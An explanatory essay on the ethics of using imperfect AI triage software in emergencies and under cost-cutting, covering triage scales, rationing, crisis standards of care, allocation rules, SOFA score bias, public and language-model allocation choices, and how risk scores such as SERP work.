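# Imperfect AI triage in emergencies and the rationing of care under cost pressure: the ethical arguments

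## Triage, rationing and levels of care

Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom clinicians treat first or, in extreme shortage, whom they treat at all. In emergency departments, a nurse usually gives each arriving patient an acuity level, often from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Hospitals have begun to use software for part of this judgement. The software makes mistakes, as nurses do, and much of the ethical argument about it concerns whether an emergency can justify using a tool that would not be good enough in normal conditions.

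Two hypothetical hospitals run the same program, which uses each patient's complaint and vital signs to propose an acuity level. It makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate in both hospitals.

After an earthquake, four hundred casualties reach one of the city's hospitals in three hours, about as many patients as its emergency department normally sees in two days. The triage nurses can't examine them all, so the hospital lets the software prioritize them. The software rates a man with a slow internal bleed at level 4, and he dies while waiting.

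It is an ordinary Tuesday at the other hospital. Last year its managers cut the number of triage nurses from six a shift to two to raise the operating margin (revenue minus cost, as a share of revenue). Two nurses can't examine everyone who comes in, so the hospital uses the software to prioritize patients. The software rates a man with a slow internal bleed at level 4, and he dies while waiting.

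Many people will judge these hospitals differently. The earthquake hospital can appeal to the emergency exception, the claim that in an emergency a hospital may use a tool or standard it could not accept in ordinary times. The cost-cutting hospital can truthfully reply that its nurses are overwhelmed too. Does the exception also cover the cost-cutting hospital? If not, what distinguishes it from the earthquake hospital, given that both have the same software and the same shortage at the triage desk?

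### From the battlefield to five levels

The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and accounts of the modern practice usually start with Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in the armies of revolutionary France and then of Napoleon. Turner and Shah describe in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (2024) how armies of the time collected the wounded only after the fighting, which often left them without care for 24 to 36 hours. Larrey put surgeons, dressings and water on light horse-drawn wagons, his "flying ambulances", which at their best cut the delay to about an hour. His rule at the field hospital was to start with "the most dangerously wounded without regard to rank or distinction", while the lightly hurt waited. Armies had always sorted their wounded somehow, as Basu points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (2026), but Larrey added the principle that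 rank should not matter.

According to *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, military triage originally put preserving manpower ahead of the health of the wounded. A soldier with a shallow cut who could be back in the line by evening would be treated first to preserve manpower, but last under Larrey's rule.

Civilian hospitals in the United States adopted triage in the 1950s and 1960s because their emergency departments had become crowded. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* notes that triage is unnecessary where there is no queue. Formal five-level scales followed in the 1990s. Australia introduced its scale in 1994. In Manchester, around 20 senior emergency doctors and nurses who thought triage in their city was chaotic wrote a common system and published it in 1996. *Manchester Triage System* reports that at least 90% of British emergency departments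 later used it. American hospitals began adopting the Emergency Severity Index in the late 1990s.

Each scale sets a target waiting time for each level. The Australian figures below come from *Drinking from the Holy Grail*, and the others come from *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*.

| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | at once | 10 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours |
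| Canadian | at once | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Manchester | at once | 10 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Emergency Severity Index | at once | 14 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 24 hours |

The triage scales agree on the most urgent level but differ on the levels below it. The target wait for a level 3 patient is half an hour on the Australian scale and an hour on the Manchester scale, so a level partly reflects a local decision about how long people can reasonably wait. The levels also measure urgency, which differs from how ill somebody is. Testicular torsion (a twisted testicle) rarely threatens a man's life, but he may lose the testicle if surgeons don't operate within hours. The Australian scale lists it among the conditions that triage nurses should look for.

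Not every decision about scarce care counts as triage. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* quotes three conditions from Iserson and colleagues: resources are at least moderately short, a health professional assesses each patient's needs by examination, and a triage officer applies a set system or criteria. Software easily fits the third condition but is harder to reconcile with the second. Basu notes that programs in emergency departments, nurse phone lines and patient portals increasingly make the first estimate of urgency, sometimes before a clinician has seen the patient. The examination condition can still be met where the program only recommends and a clinician decides (decision support), but in both invented hospitals it is more or less unmet.

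### Ordering and exclusion

Triage can mean ordering, where staff decide whom to treat first but eventually reach everyone, or exclusion, where they decide who gets no care. The usual slogans, which *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses* repeats, are "doing the best for everyone" for daily practice and "doing the best for the most" for disasters. Under the disaster slogan, triage staff also look for casualties too badly injured to survive, because treating them would tie up resources that could save others.

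Patients can be excluded from treatment after it has begun. The Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009), which a US government department commissioned during the swine flu pandemic, distinguishes primary triage (at first contact, when a patient gets an acuity level), secondary triage (after initial care) and tertiary triage (during the hospital stay). Tertiary triage may mean taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another who is more likely to live. The guidance describes it as the least practised kind and perhaps the most ethically challenging. People disagree about whether likelihood of survival is the right basis for choosing between patients.

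The line between the two acts is less firm than it sounds. Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011), in *Emergency department triage*, list both delay and the complete failure to provide necessary care among the possible harms of routine triage. Delay can become that failure without anybody deciding on it. A patient who needs surgery within two hours but reaches a surgeon after five has had a place in the queue but, for practical purposes, no care. Both men in the invented cases died this way, although neither hospital refused to treat them.

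### Rationing, with and without a refusal

Rationing means withholding, delaying or reducing care that would benefit a patient because resources are limited. An ethics task force of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, quoted in *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services*, defined it as allocation under limited availability, "which necessarily means that beneficial interventions are withheld from some individuals". Mitchell Levy, who led the task force, thought clinicians already rationed care daily when they chose whom to spend time on.

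*The impact of economic rationalization, prioritization and rationing on job satisfaction* usefully distinguishes three terms. Rationalisation is getting the same care for less money, or more care for the same money, without any patient losing anything useful. Prioritisation is ranking patients or treatments. Rationing means that somebody goes without care that would have helped. A hospital that wants to cut costs will naturally describe its measures as rationalisation, and even people who work there can find it hard to tell whether that is accurate. Wammes, Frederix and colleagues interviewed 84 people, mostly doctors, managers and board members, for *Case-studies of displacement effects in Dutch hospital care* (2020), and most found it difficult to separate efficiency measures from rationing.

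That study used a list of six forms of rationing from the policy scholar Rudolf Klein:

- denial: refusing a treatment
- selection: accepting only some of the patients who would benefit
- delay: making patients wait
- deterrence: making care awkward to reach
- deflection: sending patients to another service
- dilution: giving everybody a thinner version

The Dutch respondents mentioned all six and named delay as the main one. The delay was sometimes deliberate. One board member said that after a budget overrun, the board meets the manager and head of the department and tells them "to increase the waiting lists". Acute and cancer patients still got direct access, but other patients had to wait.

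Waiting can be a form of rationing even though every patient keeps a place in line. A queue limits how much care a hospital has to supply in a given month, and some people give up, go elsewhere or get worse before their turn. Health economists call this "rationing by waiting", and *A systematic review of strategies used for controlling consumer moral hazard* describes it as a substitute for user charges in national health systems, where patients wait instead of paying. It is unclear how much the Dutch queues hurt anyone. Most respondents said that competing hospitals had room for the patients, and they struggled to identify direct effects on health. But this is reassuring only if another hospital has room and the patient is well enough to travel to it.

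Diluted care is harder to see than delayed care. When a ward has too few nurses, they skip or postpone parts of their work, such as a full assessment. *From awareness to action* calls this implicit rationing of nursing care, because individual nurses decide on the spot what to cut, without a written rule. The cost-cutting hospital rations by both delay and dilution, because patients wait longer and most of them get a program's estimate instead of an examination.

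None of these definitions mentions where the scarcity came from. On their terms both hospitals ration, and the earthquake makes no difference to that.

### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

Disaster medicine defines crisis standards of care partly by their cause. The Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine) defined them in 2009 as "a substantial change in usual healthcare operations and the level of care" that hospitals can deliver, made necessary by a pervasive disaster such as pandemic influenza or a catastrophic one such as an earthquake. Specific circumstances must justify the change, and the 2009 definition also required a formal declaration by a state government. The National Academy of Medicine's *Quick Guide for Emergency Planners* (2020) moved away from the declaration requirement, on the ground that crisis conditions arise in hospitals whether or not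 anyone declares them.

The key words here are "made necessary". In a 2013 toolkit from the National Academies Press, a committee repeated the institute's earlier remark that entering crisis care is "a forced choice, based on the emerging situation". The institute also insisted that ethical norms stay the same in a disaster. Clinicians still owe each patient the best care they can reasonably give, but the disaster changes how much they can give.

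Crisis care is the far end of a scale with two earlier stages. In conventional care, a hospital uses its normal staff, space and supplies, even if it is very busy. In contingency care it changes its methods, but the results for patients should stay about the same. In crisis care the changes put patients at significantly greater risk, and decisions shift from what is best for each patient towards what is best for all of them together. Kearns, Cairns and Cairns (2014), in *Surge Capacity and Capability*, give examples for every stage:

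| | Staff | Space | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Nurses stay on after their shift ends | Patients lie in beds in the hall | Staff fetch extra ventilators from other floors |
| Contingency | Dermatologists or psychiatrists help with acutely ill patients | The hospital treats patients in conference rooms | Doctors substitute one medicine or fluid for another |
| Crisis | Anyone willing and able to help does so | Tents go up in the car park | Staff buy from the local drug store and use items off label |

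The level of care depends on the hospital as well as the event. *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (Rao, Sobel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical emergency department with five possible botulism patients in respiratory distress. Some hospitals could manage them with conventional care, while others would need contingency or crisis care.

Covid-19 showed that no sharp line separates contingency from crisis, according to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, though planners usually draw one. The paper singles out staffing, where small changes don't fit cleanly into either category. If each nurse takes on one more patient, and another the next month, no single step looks like the start of a crisis. The paper suggests that hospitals in a region agree on a staffing ratio that counts as "in crisis".

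This matters for the cost-cutting hospital, which is short of staff. Its number of patients per triage nurse might well put it on the crisis side of such a ratio, but it does not meet the institute's definition because no disaster made the change necessary. One could object that this settles the question by definition, since the patients in its waiting room run the same risk whatever the planners call it. The objection is fair, because the definition reflects a judgement that the cause of a shortage matters, and that judgement still needs a reason. The distinction is also less clear in ordinary practice. *Duty to Plan* (2020) observes that hospitals routinely use some crisis principles to cope with seasonal outbreaks, full beds and drug shortages, none of which need be a catastrophe.

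### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which harms that patient by making them wait too long. Overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are. It harms that patient too, through unnecessary tests or a larger bill, but it mainly harms other patients, who wait longer because the staff and equipment they need are in use. Families can often find out that a hospital undertriaged a relative, but hardly anyone learns that they waited an extra forty minutes because a nurse rated someone else too high.

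Both errors are common without AI. Basu describes a 2023 audit by a Kaiser Permanente research network that covered 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments. It compared the Emergency Severity Index level that patients received with the care they turned out to need. Overtriage occurred in 28.9% of visits and undertriage in 3.3% (176,131 visits). Of the patients who went on to need a life-saving intervention, only about two thirds were identified by the index as the sickest on arrival. The audit used hindsight, so some of these errors were probably unavoidable given what a nurse could know at the time.

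Black patients were also 19% more likely than white patients to receive too low a rating. Patients who had recently been in intensive care were 37% more likely to be rated too low, even though their charts recorded this warning sign.

The harm from a triage error depends on how long the queue is. Suppose a hospital using the Manchester scale puts a patient at level 3 who belongs at level 2. If the hospital meets its targets, the patient waits an hour instead of ten minutes, a delay of fifty minutes. If everybody waits five times the target, the patient waits five hours instead of fifty minutes, a delay of more than four hours. An earthquake can lengthen waits that much, and so can cutting the number of triage nurses from six to two.

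## Who should be treated first when not everyone can be

Anyone who says a nurse rated a patient too low assumes there is a correct order that places the patient higher. Hardly anyone would dispute that order for the man with the internal bleed. But doctors who agree on every medical fact about two patients can still disagree about who should go first, and no further test will settle it.

### Eight rules in four families

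In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sorted the simple rules proposed for rationing care into four families: those that treat people equally, those that favour the worst off, those that aim for the greatest total benefit, and those that promote and reward usefulness to society. In 2020, Emanuel, Persad and eight co-authors applied the same families to ventilators and intensive care beds in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, and ranked the rules for a pandemic.

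| Family | Rule | Verdict in 2009 | Role in a pandemic (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Lottery | Keep | Chooses between patients with similar prognoses |
| Equal treatment | First come, first served | Reject | None |
| Worst off | Sickest first | Reject | Only where it also maximises benefit |
| Worst off | Youngest first | Keep | Only where it also maximises benefit |
| Greatest benefit | Most lives saved | Keep | Top priority |
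| Greatest benefit | Most years of life saved | Keep | Top priority, but mainly between patients equally likely to survive |
| Usefulness | Priority to people who will help save others | Keep for some public health emergencies | Health workers go first |
| Usefulness | Priority to people who have made sacrifices | Keep for irreplaceable people with serious losses | Breaks ties in favour of health workers and research volunteers |

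Persad and colleagues call a rule insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it includes something that doesn't. An insufficient rule can still be part of a larger system, but any system that includes a flawed rule is itself flawed. A lottery is insufficient because it would choose at random between somebody who could gain 40 years of life and somebody who could gain four months. First come, first served favours people who hear about a treatment early, travel fast and can queue without missing work, although it looks as impartial as a lottery. Persad and colleagues reject it because, in practice, it lets wealth and connections affect who is treated.

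They also reject treating the sickest first, which is the rule emergency departments use. They object that how ill somebody is today is morally arbitrary. If a scarce liver goes to a patient whose liver has suddenly failed, a second patient with slowly progressing disease goes without, and may be worse off when their own liver fails later. The rule makes most sense when a shortage is about to pass, because staff can then save the sickest now and the others afterwards. The earthquake hospital's shortage will pass. The cost-cutting hospital has two triage nurses on every shift and no prospect of more, and sicker arrivals there can overtake a level 4 patient on any day of the year.

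Rules that reward usefulness to society have the worst record. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, and favoured parents and churchgoers. One critic objected that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have stood little chance of treatment there. The 2020 ranking rewards usefulness only by putting health workers first, because other patients will die if too few health workers are fit to work.

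Emanuel and colleagues give benefit the highest priority because they think it is hard to ask staff and the public for sacrifices that will not save lives. They would treat patients who could recover with treatment before those who will probably die anyway or probably recover without it. They accept that doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better prognosis, and deny that this is killing. Planners in Europe reached similar views on benefit within weeks. Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, compared guidelines from six countries and found that all of them relied on prognosis and none favoured a lottery or order of arrival. The guidelines differed on whether only short-term survival should count.

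### One ventilator, three patients

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients, and the doctors know each patient's exact chance of survival with and without it.

| Patient | Survival without ventilator | Survival with ventilator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| C | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

A sickest-first rule gives the ventilator to C, who is most likely to die without it. A rule that favours the patient most likely to survive gives it to A, and a rule that aims for the greatest gain gives it to B. A lottery gives each patient a one in three chance, so its expected gain is the average of the three gains.

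| Rule | Who gets the ventilator | Expected extra survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest gain | B | 0.40 |
| Lottery | Any of the three | 0.20 |
| Sickest first | C | 0.15 |
| Likeliest survivor | A | 0.05 |

If a hundred hospitals faced this choice, the greatest-gain rule would save about 40 people who would otherwise have died, and the likeliest-survivor rule about 5. That rule does worse here than drawing lots, because A would probably have lived without treatment.

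Suppose the hospital has a program that perfectly predicts each patient's risk of death without a ventilator. It puts C's risk at 95%, B's at 70% and A's at 10%. A hospital that treats the highest risk first is following the sickest-first rule and chooses C. One that treats the lowest risk first, on the ground that resources should go to people who will live, chooses A. Neither gives the ventilator to B. Greater accuracy wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect. The program would also need to predict the chance of survival with treatment, which is the second column of the table.

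*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) simulates 500 patients competing for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. Total benefit was 18–25% higher when the beds and scans went to the patients with the most to gain than when they went to patients above a risk threshold, although the predictions were equally accurate. Allocating by expected benefit was almost certain to do better, because the simulation scored policies largely by that same benefit. The size of the gap depends on the invented patients, and it could be larger or smaller in a real emergency department.

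Even together, the two columns don't determine who should get the ventilator. Suppose B is 80 and would live perhaps 8 more years after recovering, while C is 20 and would live perhaps 60. The ventilator would give B an expected 0.40 × 8 = 3.2 more years of life and C 0.15 × 60 = 9, so C should get it if the aim is to save the most years of life, and B if the aim is to save the most lives. Someone who thinks C has the strongest claim simply because C is closest to death has not made an arithmetical mistake either. As Persad and colleagues write, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Every triage tool therefore needs a moral rule as well as a prediction, and the designer, the hospital or the nurse who reads the output supplies that rule.

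### Changing the rule in a crisis

Planners commonly expect hospitals to switch from treating the sickest patients first to treating those most likely to survive when conditions get bad enough. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) presents an economic model of that switch. In the model, the best policy changes from helping the weakest to helping the strongest once ventilators become too scarce relative to the number of vulnerable patients.

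This depends on the model's assumption that a ventilator multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a patient at 20% rises to 30% and a patient at 50% rises to 75%, so the stronger patient always gains more. But the factor ranges from about 1.06 for A to 4 for C, and B, the patient in the middle, gains most. A crisis may be a good reason to pursue the greatest gain, but whether the strongest patients gain most is a medical question about the treatment.

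The paper also finds a problem with switching rules at a fixed threshold. Suppose that, with the same two patients and one ventilator, the hospital judges a situation by the worse-off patient's chance of survival in normal times and by the average chance in a crisis, which is anything below 40%. If staff apply the crisis rule and treat the stronger patient, the average is 47.5%, which is not a crisis. If they apply the normal rule and treat the weaker patient, the worse-off patient's chance is 30%, which is a crisis. Whichever rule they choose, the result shows that they should have used the other. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by gradually reducing the priority for the worst off as conditions worsen, and by requiring that the level of welfare used to choose the rule match the level that the rule produces.

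### The organ-failure score

Many Covid-19 plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, to help decide who should be treated first. SOFA scores the severity of failure in six organ systems, for a total from 0 to 24. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, a 2020 review, covered 26 state guidelines. Fifteen recommended SOFA and three recommended a modified version. According to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, New York's plan put patients with a score of 7 or less in the top priority tier, those with 8 to 11 in the middle tier and those with 12 or more in the bottom tier, with a lottery inside each tier.

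Patients with lower scores go first, so if A, B and C's scores matched their risk of death, A would get the ventilator. This is defensible if doctors apply the score only to patients who will certainly die without a ventilator, because the patient most likely to survive with one then also gains the most from it. But some states' plans use SOFA to allocate intensive care in general, where many patients have a fair chance of surviving without it.

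The score also has to predict survival reasonably well, and Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, found that it barely did. They studied 7,660 critically ill adults, about 90% of them with Covid-19, at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest. They measured how often the score ranked a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the hospitals set aside for testing, SOFA reached 0.54 and New York's three tiers reached 0.51. Adding the patient's age raised the figure to 0.62, according to the results section (the abstract gives 0.66, the figure from the hospitals where they built the score).

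SOFA's errors also varied with age. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. It predicted that 14% of patients over 80 would die, but 31% did. If the goal was to save the most lives, a hospital that followed SOFA would have given young adults too little priority and very old patients too much.

None of these hospitals ran out of ventilators, so the study measured how well the score predicts survival with life support. Researchers cannot ethically withhold ventilators to measure survival without it. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, therefore assume that any patient who loses a ventilator, or never gets one, dies. They use records of 2,365 New York patients from spring 2020 to compare eight strategies, including several states' plans, a lottery and order of arrival. They have published the method but not yet which strategy saves the most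 people.

The racial errors in SOFA may be more serious than its general weakness. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that, among 95,549 intensive care patients, Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. The score overestimates Black patients' risk of death, so a plan that puts low scores first wrongly lowers their priority. Hermsen and colleagues trace part of this to creatinine, a blood marker that the score uses for kidney function. They describe their version that includes age as more equitable, but in the test hospitals it lowered predicted mortality for Black patients only from 13.6% to 13.4%, while 12.0% died.

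A fair defence of SOFA is that Covid-19 was a new disease, so planners had little way of knowing how well the score would predict deaths from it. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, a 2024 study, found that age was the better predictor among Covid-19 patients, while the score was better in a separate group of intensive care patients. Several crisis plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign of poor survival, yet only 33% of the Covid-19 patients with such scores died. An AI program trained before an emergency could likewise misjudge patients' chances of survival.

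### Disability, age and fairness

Disability advocates object most strongly to plans that exclude patients before anyone calculates a score. Eleven of the 26 state guidelines listed exclusions, and some named conditions such as severe dementia or metastatic cancer. According to *No protocol and no liability* (2020), the federal Office for Civil Rights reviewed Alabama's 2010 guidelines over alleged discrimination based on intellectual disability and strict age cut-offs. An intellectual disability does not necessarily make a patient less likely to survive pneumonia, and when it doesn't, excluding that patient does not save more lives.

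Conditions that do shorten life are harder to judge. Maryland's plan added three points for any illness likely to kill within a year. A patient with a SOFA score of 8 and advanced cancer therefore had four points, the same as a patient with a score of 15 and no other illness. Someone who wants to save the most years of life can defend this, but someone who wants to save the most lives has to ask why the cancer patient should lose a place to a person less likely to leave the hospital alive. Walsh and colleagues also note that doctors' estimates of long-term survival may be too unreliable for such rules.

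Age can enter a triage plan as evidence about who will survive, or as a value, because a young patient has lived fewer years. Emanuel and colleagues use it mostly in the first way. After guidance from the Office for Civil Rights, many states removed age from their plans, and Hermsen, Persad and colleagues argue that this leads to more deaths. In their combined score, each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 18.5 and a 30-year-old with a score of 12 gets 15.1, so the younger patient, who has the lower combined score, goes first despite much worse organ failure. An opponent can accept that including age predicts deaths better and still object that it penalizes individual patients for a fact about their age group. But organ scores are also group statistics, so the opponent should explain why the objection doesn't apply to them.

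A triage plan that maximises benefit can be unfair to patients whose prognoses are worse because poverty or racism has damaged their health, since they get less care as a result of an earlier wrong. Reid, in *Triage of critical care resources in COVID-19*, denies that ethicists ever agreed on putting outcomes first and argues for a larger role for justice. Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann (2024), in *The role of social justice in triage revisited*, accept that every way of combining justice with efficiency has moral drawbacks. They propose that planners consider the wider social impact of triage before deciding whether efficiency should be the main aim.

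These arguments concern ventilators, which some patients will not get, whereas most emergency patients are waiting in a queue. In *Emergency care, triage, and fairness*, Lauridsen (2020) argues that triage by acuity rests on preserving patients' core capabilities. This explains why a patient with a heart attack goes before one with a sprained wrist, but not how to rank the sprained wrist against an earache. Lauridsen calls such patients sub-acute and says they form the largest group in emergency departments. He proposes a "real dialogue model" for them and more professional autonomy for the clinicians who decide. A program that gives every arrival a level will rank these patients too, and on this view it does so by a standard that was never meant for them. However, dialogue takes staff time, which neither of the two invented hospitals can spare.

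### What the public chooses

People have some claim to be heard on rules that may decide whether they live, though public opinion can't prove a rule right. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran three online experiments with 1,868 US residents in April and May 2020. In the first, each participant read about a hospital that had adopted one rule, then said on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the policy was good and whether they would choose that hospital. When resources were scarce, the average rating was 5.10 for treating the most seriously ill first, 4.59 for saving the most lives, 3.50 for order of arrival and 2.23 for importance to society. These averages exclude 182 of the 622 participants, who failed questions checking their understanding of the scenario.

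Opinion changed when the hospital would take a resource from one patient to give it to another. The only policy with clear support in that case was to leave the resource with the first patient until that patient recovered or died (4.54). Participants also read that a policy of saving the most lives gave people of colour less priority because earlier risk factors had lowered their chances of survival. A hospital that kept this policy scored 3.90, while one that gave people of colour equal priority, with fewer survivors overall, scored 4.91. The differences for disabled and elderly patients were smaller and could have been due to chance.

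Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to choose between two patients who needed the same ventilator. The researchers randomly varied eight attributes of each patient to isolate the effect of each attribute. Having an 80% rather than a 20% chance of survival raised a patient's probability of selection by 29.9 percentage points. Being 75 rather than 25 lowered it by 28.3 points. Neither disability nor already being on the ventilator had a detectable effect. Participants also rated the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6. Best prognosis scored highest at 5.0, sickest first scored 4.2 and the lottery scored lowest at 2.4.

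The two studies' results differ on treating the sickest first and on taking a ventilator away. This may be partly because Buckwalter and Peterson told participants outright that the hospital would take resources from patients, while in the later study "already ventilated" was one of eight lines in a profile.

Neither study shows whether the public would pick A or B. In Keßler and Krumpal's scenario, patients had virtually no chance without the ventilator, so the patient most likely to survive was always the one who gained most. Buckwalter and Peterson described saving the most lives as giving priority to those with "the best chances of recovery", which also doesn't separate the two rules. People who supported it may have been thinking of a patient like B.

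### What language models choose

Large language models can now support decisions in hospitals, and they may supply a moral rule that no one there has written down. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each model read about two patients who needed a kidney when only one was available. Patient A had no harmful habits, while patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped. The model could give the kidney to either patient or leave the choice to chance, and the researchers compared its answers with those of people in an earlier study.

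Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to patient A. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%, and most configurations chose at random in nearly every response. Judgments of blame do not explain the difference, because in a related set of cases the models rated the responsibility of patients like B for their habits at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. But the models rated allocating a kidney on that basis as much more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9.

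The models' choices differed from those of the participants, which the paper describes as a gap between models and human values, but they differed less clearly from medical ethics. The two patients in the scenario were medically equal, and Emanuel and colleagues recommend choosing at random between patients with similar prognoses, as most of the models did. On this question the models were closer to the ethicists than to the public, since respondents to Keßler and Krumpal's survey rated a lottery the least fair procedure.

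The study has limits as a guide for hospitals because a kidney case with two clear alternatives is very different from a crowded waiting room, each condition had only ten sessions per model, and the human participants were mostly Western and educated. The disagreement among the models may matter more to hospitals than their average. Llama-4-Scout gave the kidney to patient A almost every time and never chose at random, while GPT-5.4-mini chose patient B in about a fifth of trials. A hospital that switched to another supplier's model could change who gets priority without any manager, doctor or ethics committee deciding to.

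## How AI triage tools work and how accurate they are

Any rule for deciding which patients go first requires an estimate of each patient's condition, and three kinds of program now supply one. Risk scores use a few measurements to estimate the probability of an event, such as death within 30 days. Language models read what a nurse or doctor has written about a patient and propose an acuity level. Chatbots and symptom checkers answer people at home, who then decide whether to go to hospital. A nurse can compare a risk score with the patient at the desk, but someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have nobody to check the answer. Results for one kind of program are weak evidence about the others.

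### From vital signs to an acuity level

In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe a decision-support tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced at different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. The triage nurse records the usual information: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, current medical problems, and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). A machine-learning model fitted to the particular hospital uses these entries to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: critical care (defined as death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission to hospital.

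Thresholds then convert the probabilities into a level from 1 to 5. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. For other patients, the chance of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short plain-language explanation of which entries raised or lowered the estimate. The nurse can accept the recommended level or assign a different one.

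Which urgent patients a triage tool misses depends heavily on its thresholds. Suppose a hospital sends everybody with at least a 5% chance of emergency surgery to level 2. A man with a slow internal bleed arrives with stomach pain, a slightly fast pulse and normal blood pressure. The program estimates his chance at 4% and assigns him to level 4. That estimate may be accurate, meaning that four of every 100 patients who look like him on arrival need an operation, and he is one of the four. A threshold of 3% would have caught him, but it would also have moved up everyone else between 3% and 5%, and about 96 in 100 of them don't need surgery. A hospital with a short queue can use the lower threshold more easily than one with four hundred people waiting.

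The level also determines where a patient goes. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to treatment, and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a "fast track" area for simple cases. Level 3 patients typically wait longest, so moving a patient from level 3 to level 4 can shorten the wait if level 4 is the right rating.

### The area under the curve

Researchers usually summarise a risk score's performance with the area under the curve, which is how often the score ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Hermsen and colleagues used this measure for SOFA.

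Suppose two patients died, with scores of 30 and 22, and three survived, with scores of 25, 18 and 12. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in every pair except 22 and 25, so the area under the curve is 5/6, or 0.83.

The area under the curve does not depend on the cut-off, which determines who waits. With a cut-off of 26, the hospital identifies one of the two patients who died and raises no false alarms. With a cut-off of 20, it identifies both but also flags one survivor. The area under the curve is 0.83 either way. It also does not measure calibration, which is whether stated risks match outcomes. For example, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk should have the event. Adding ten points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but a cut-off of 26 would then flag four of the five patients. A program with an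 excellent area under the curve can therefore give many patients the wrong triage level.

### SERP, a score with six inputs

The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), from Singapore, is simple enough to calculate by hand. Xie, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool*, began with 26 candidate variables from the records of Singapore General Hospital. They used machine learning to rank the variables, then added them until accuracy had almost stopped improving. The version that predicts death within 30 days uses age, heart rate, breathing rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and history of cancer. Each contributes a fixed number of points, and a higher total means a higher risk.

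Here are the points for three invented patients.

| Input | Man of 45, slow internal bleed | Woman of 82, sprained wrist, cancer that has spread | Man of 25, testicular torsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 6 (98 a minute) | 2 (76) | 2 (90) |
| Breathing rate | 0 (18 a minute) | 0 (16) | 0 (18) |
| Systolic pressure | 2 (118) | 2 (135) | 2 (130) |
| Diastolic pressure | 0 (76) | 0 (80) | 0 (80) |
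| Cancer | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 37 | 4 |

The woman with the sprained wrist scores highest by a wide margin. This ranking is quite sensible as a forecast of who will die within a month, but it is a poor guide to who needs a doctor in the next hour. The score has no input for the patient's complaint, so it can't distinguish a sprained wrist from a heart attack.

SERP's designers intend it to adjust a nurse's judgement, with the nurse making the final decision. Nurses in Singapore use a national scale with four categories, from P1 (life-threatening) to P4 (not an emergency). *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of combining the scale with SERP, both with a cut-off of 26 points out of 59. (The published points for the 30-day version add up to a maximum of 61.) In the two-way version,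 a score of 26 or more suggests moving the patient up one category, and a lower score suggests moving the patient down one. In the upward-only version, high scores have the same effect, but low scores change nothing.

| Method | Area under the curve, death within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Nurse's category alone | 0.722 |
| Nurse's category, adjusted upwards only | 0.812 |
| Nurse's category, adjusted both ways | 0.828 |

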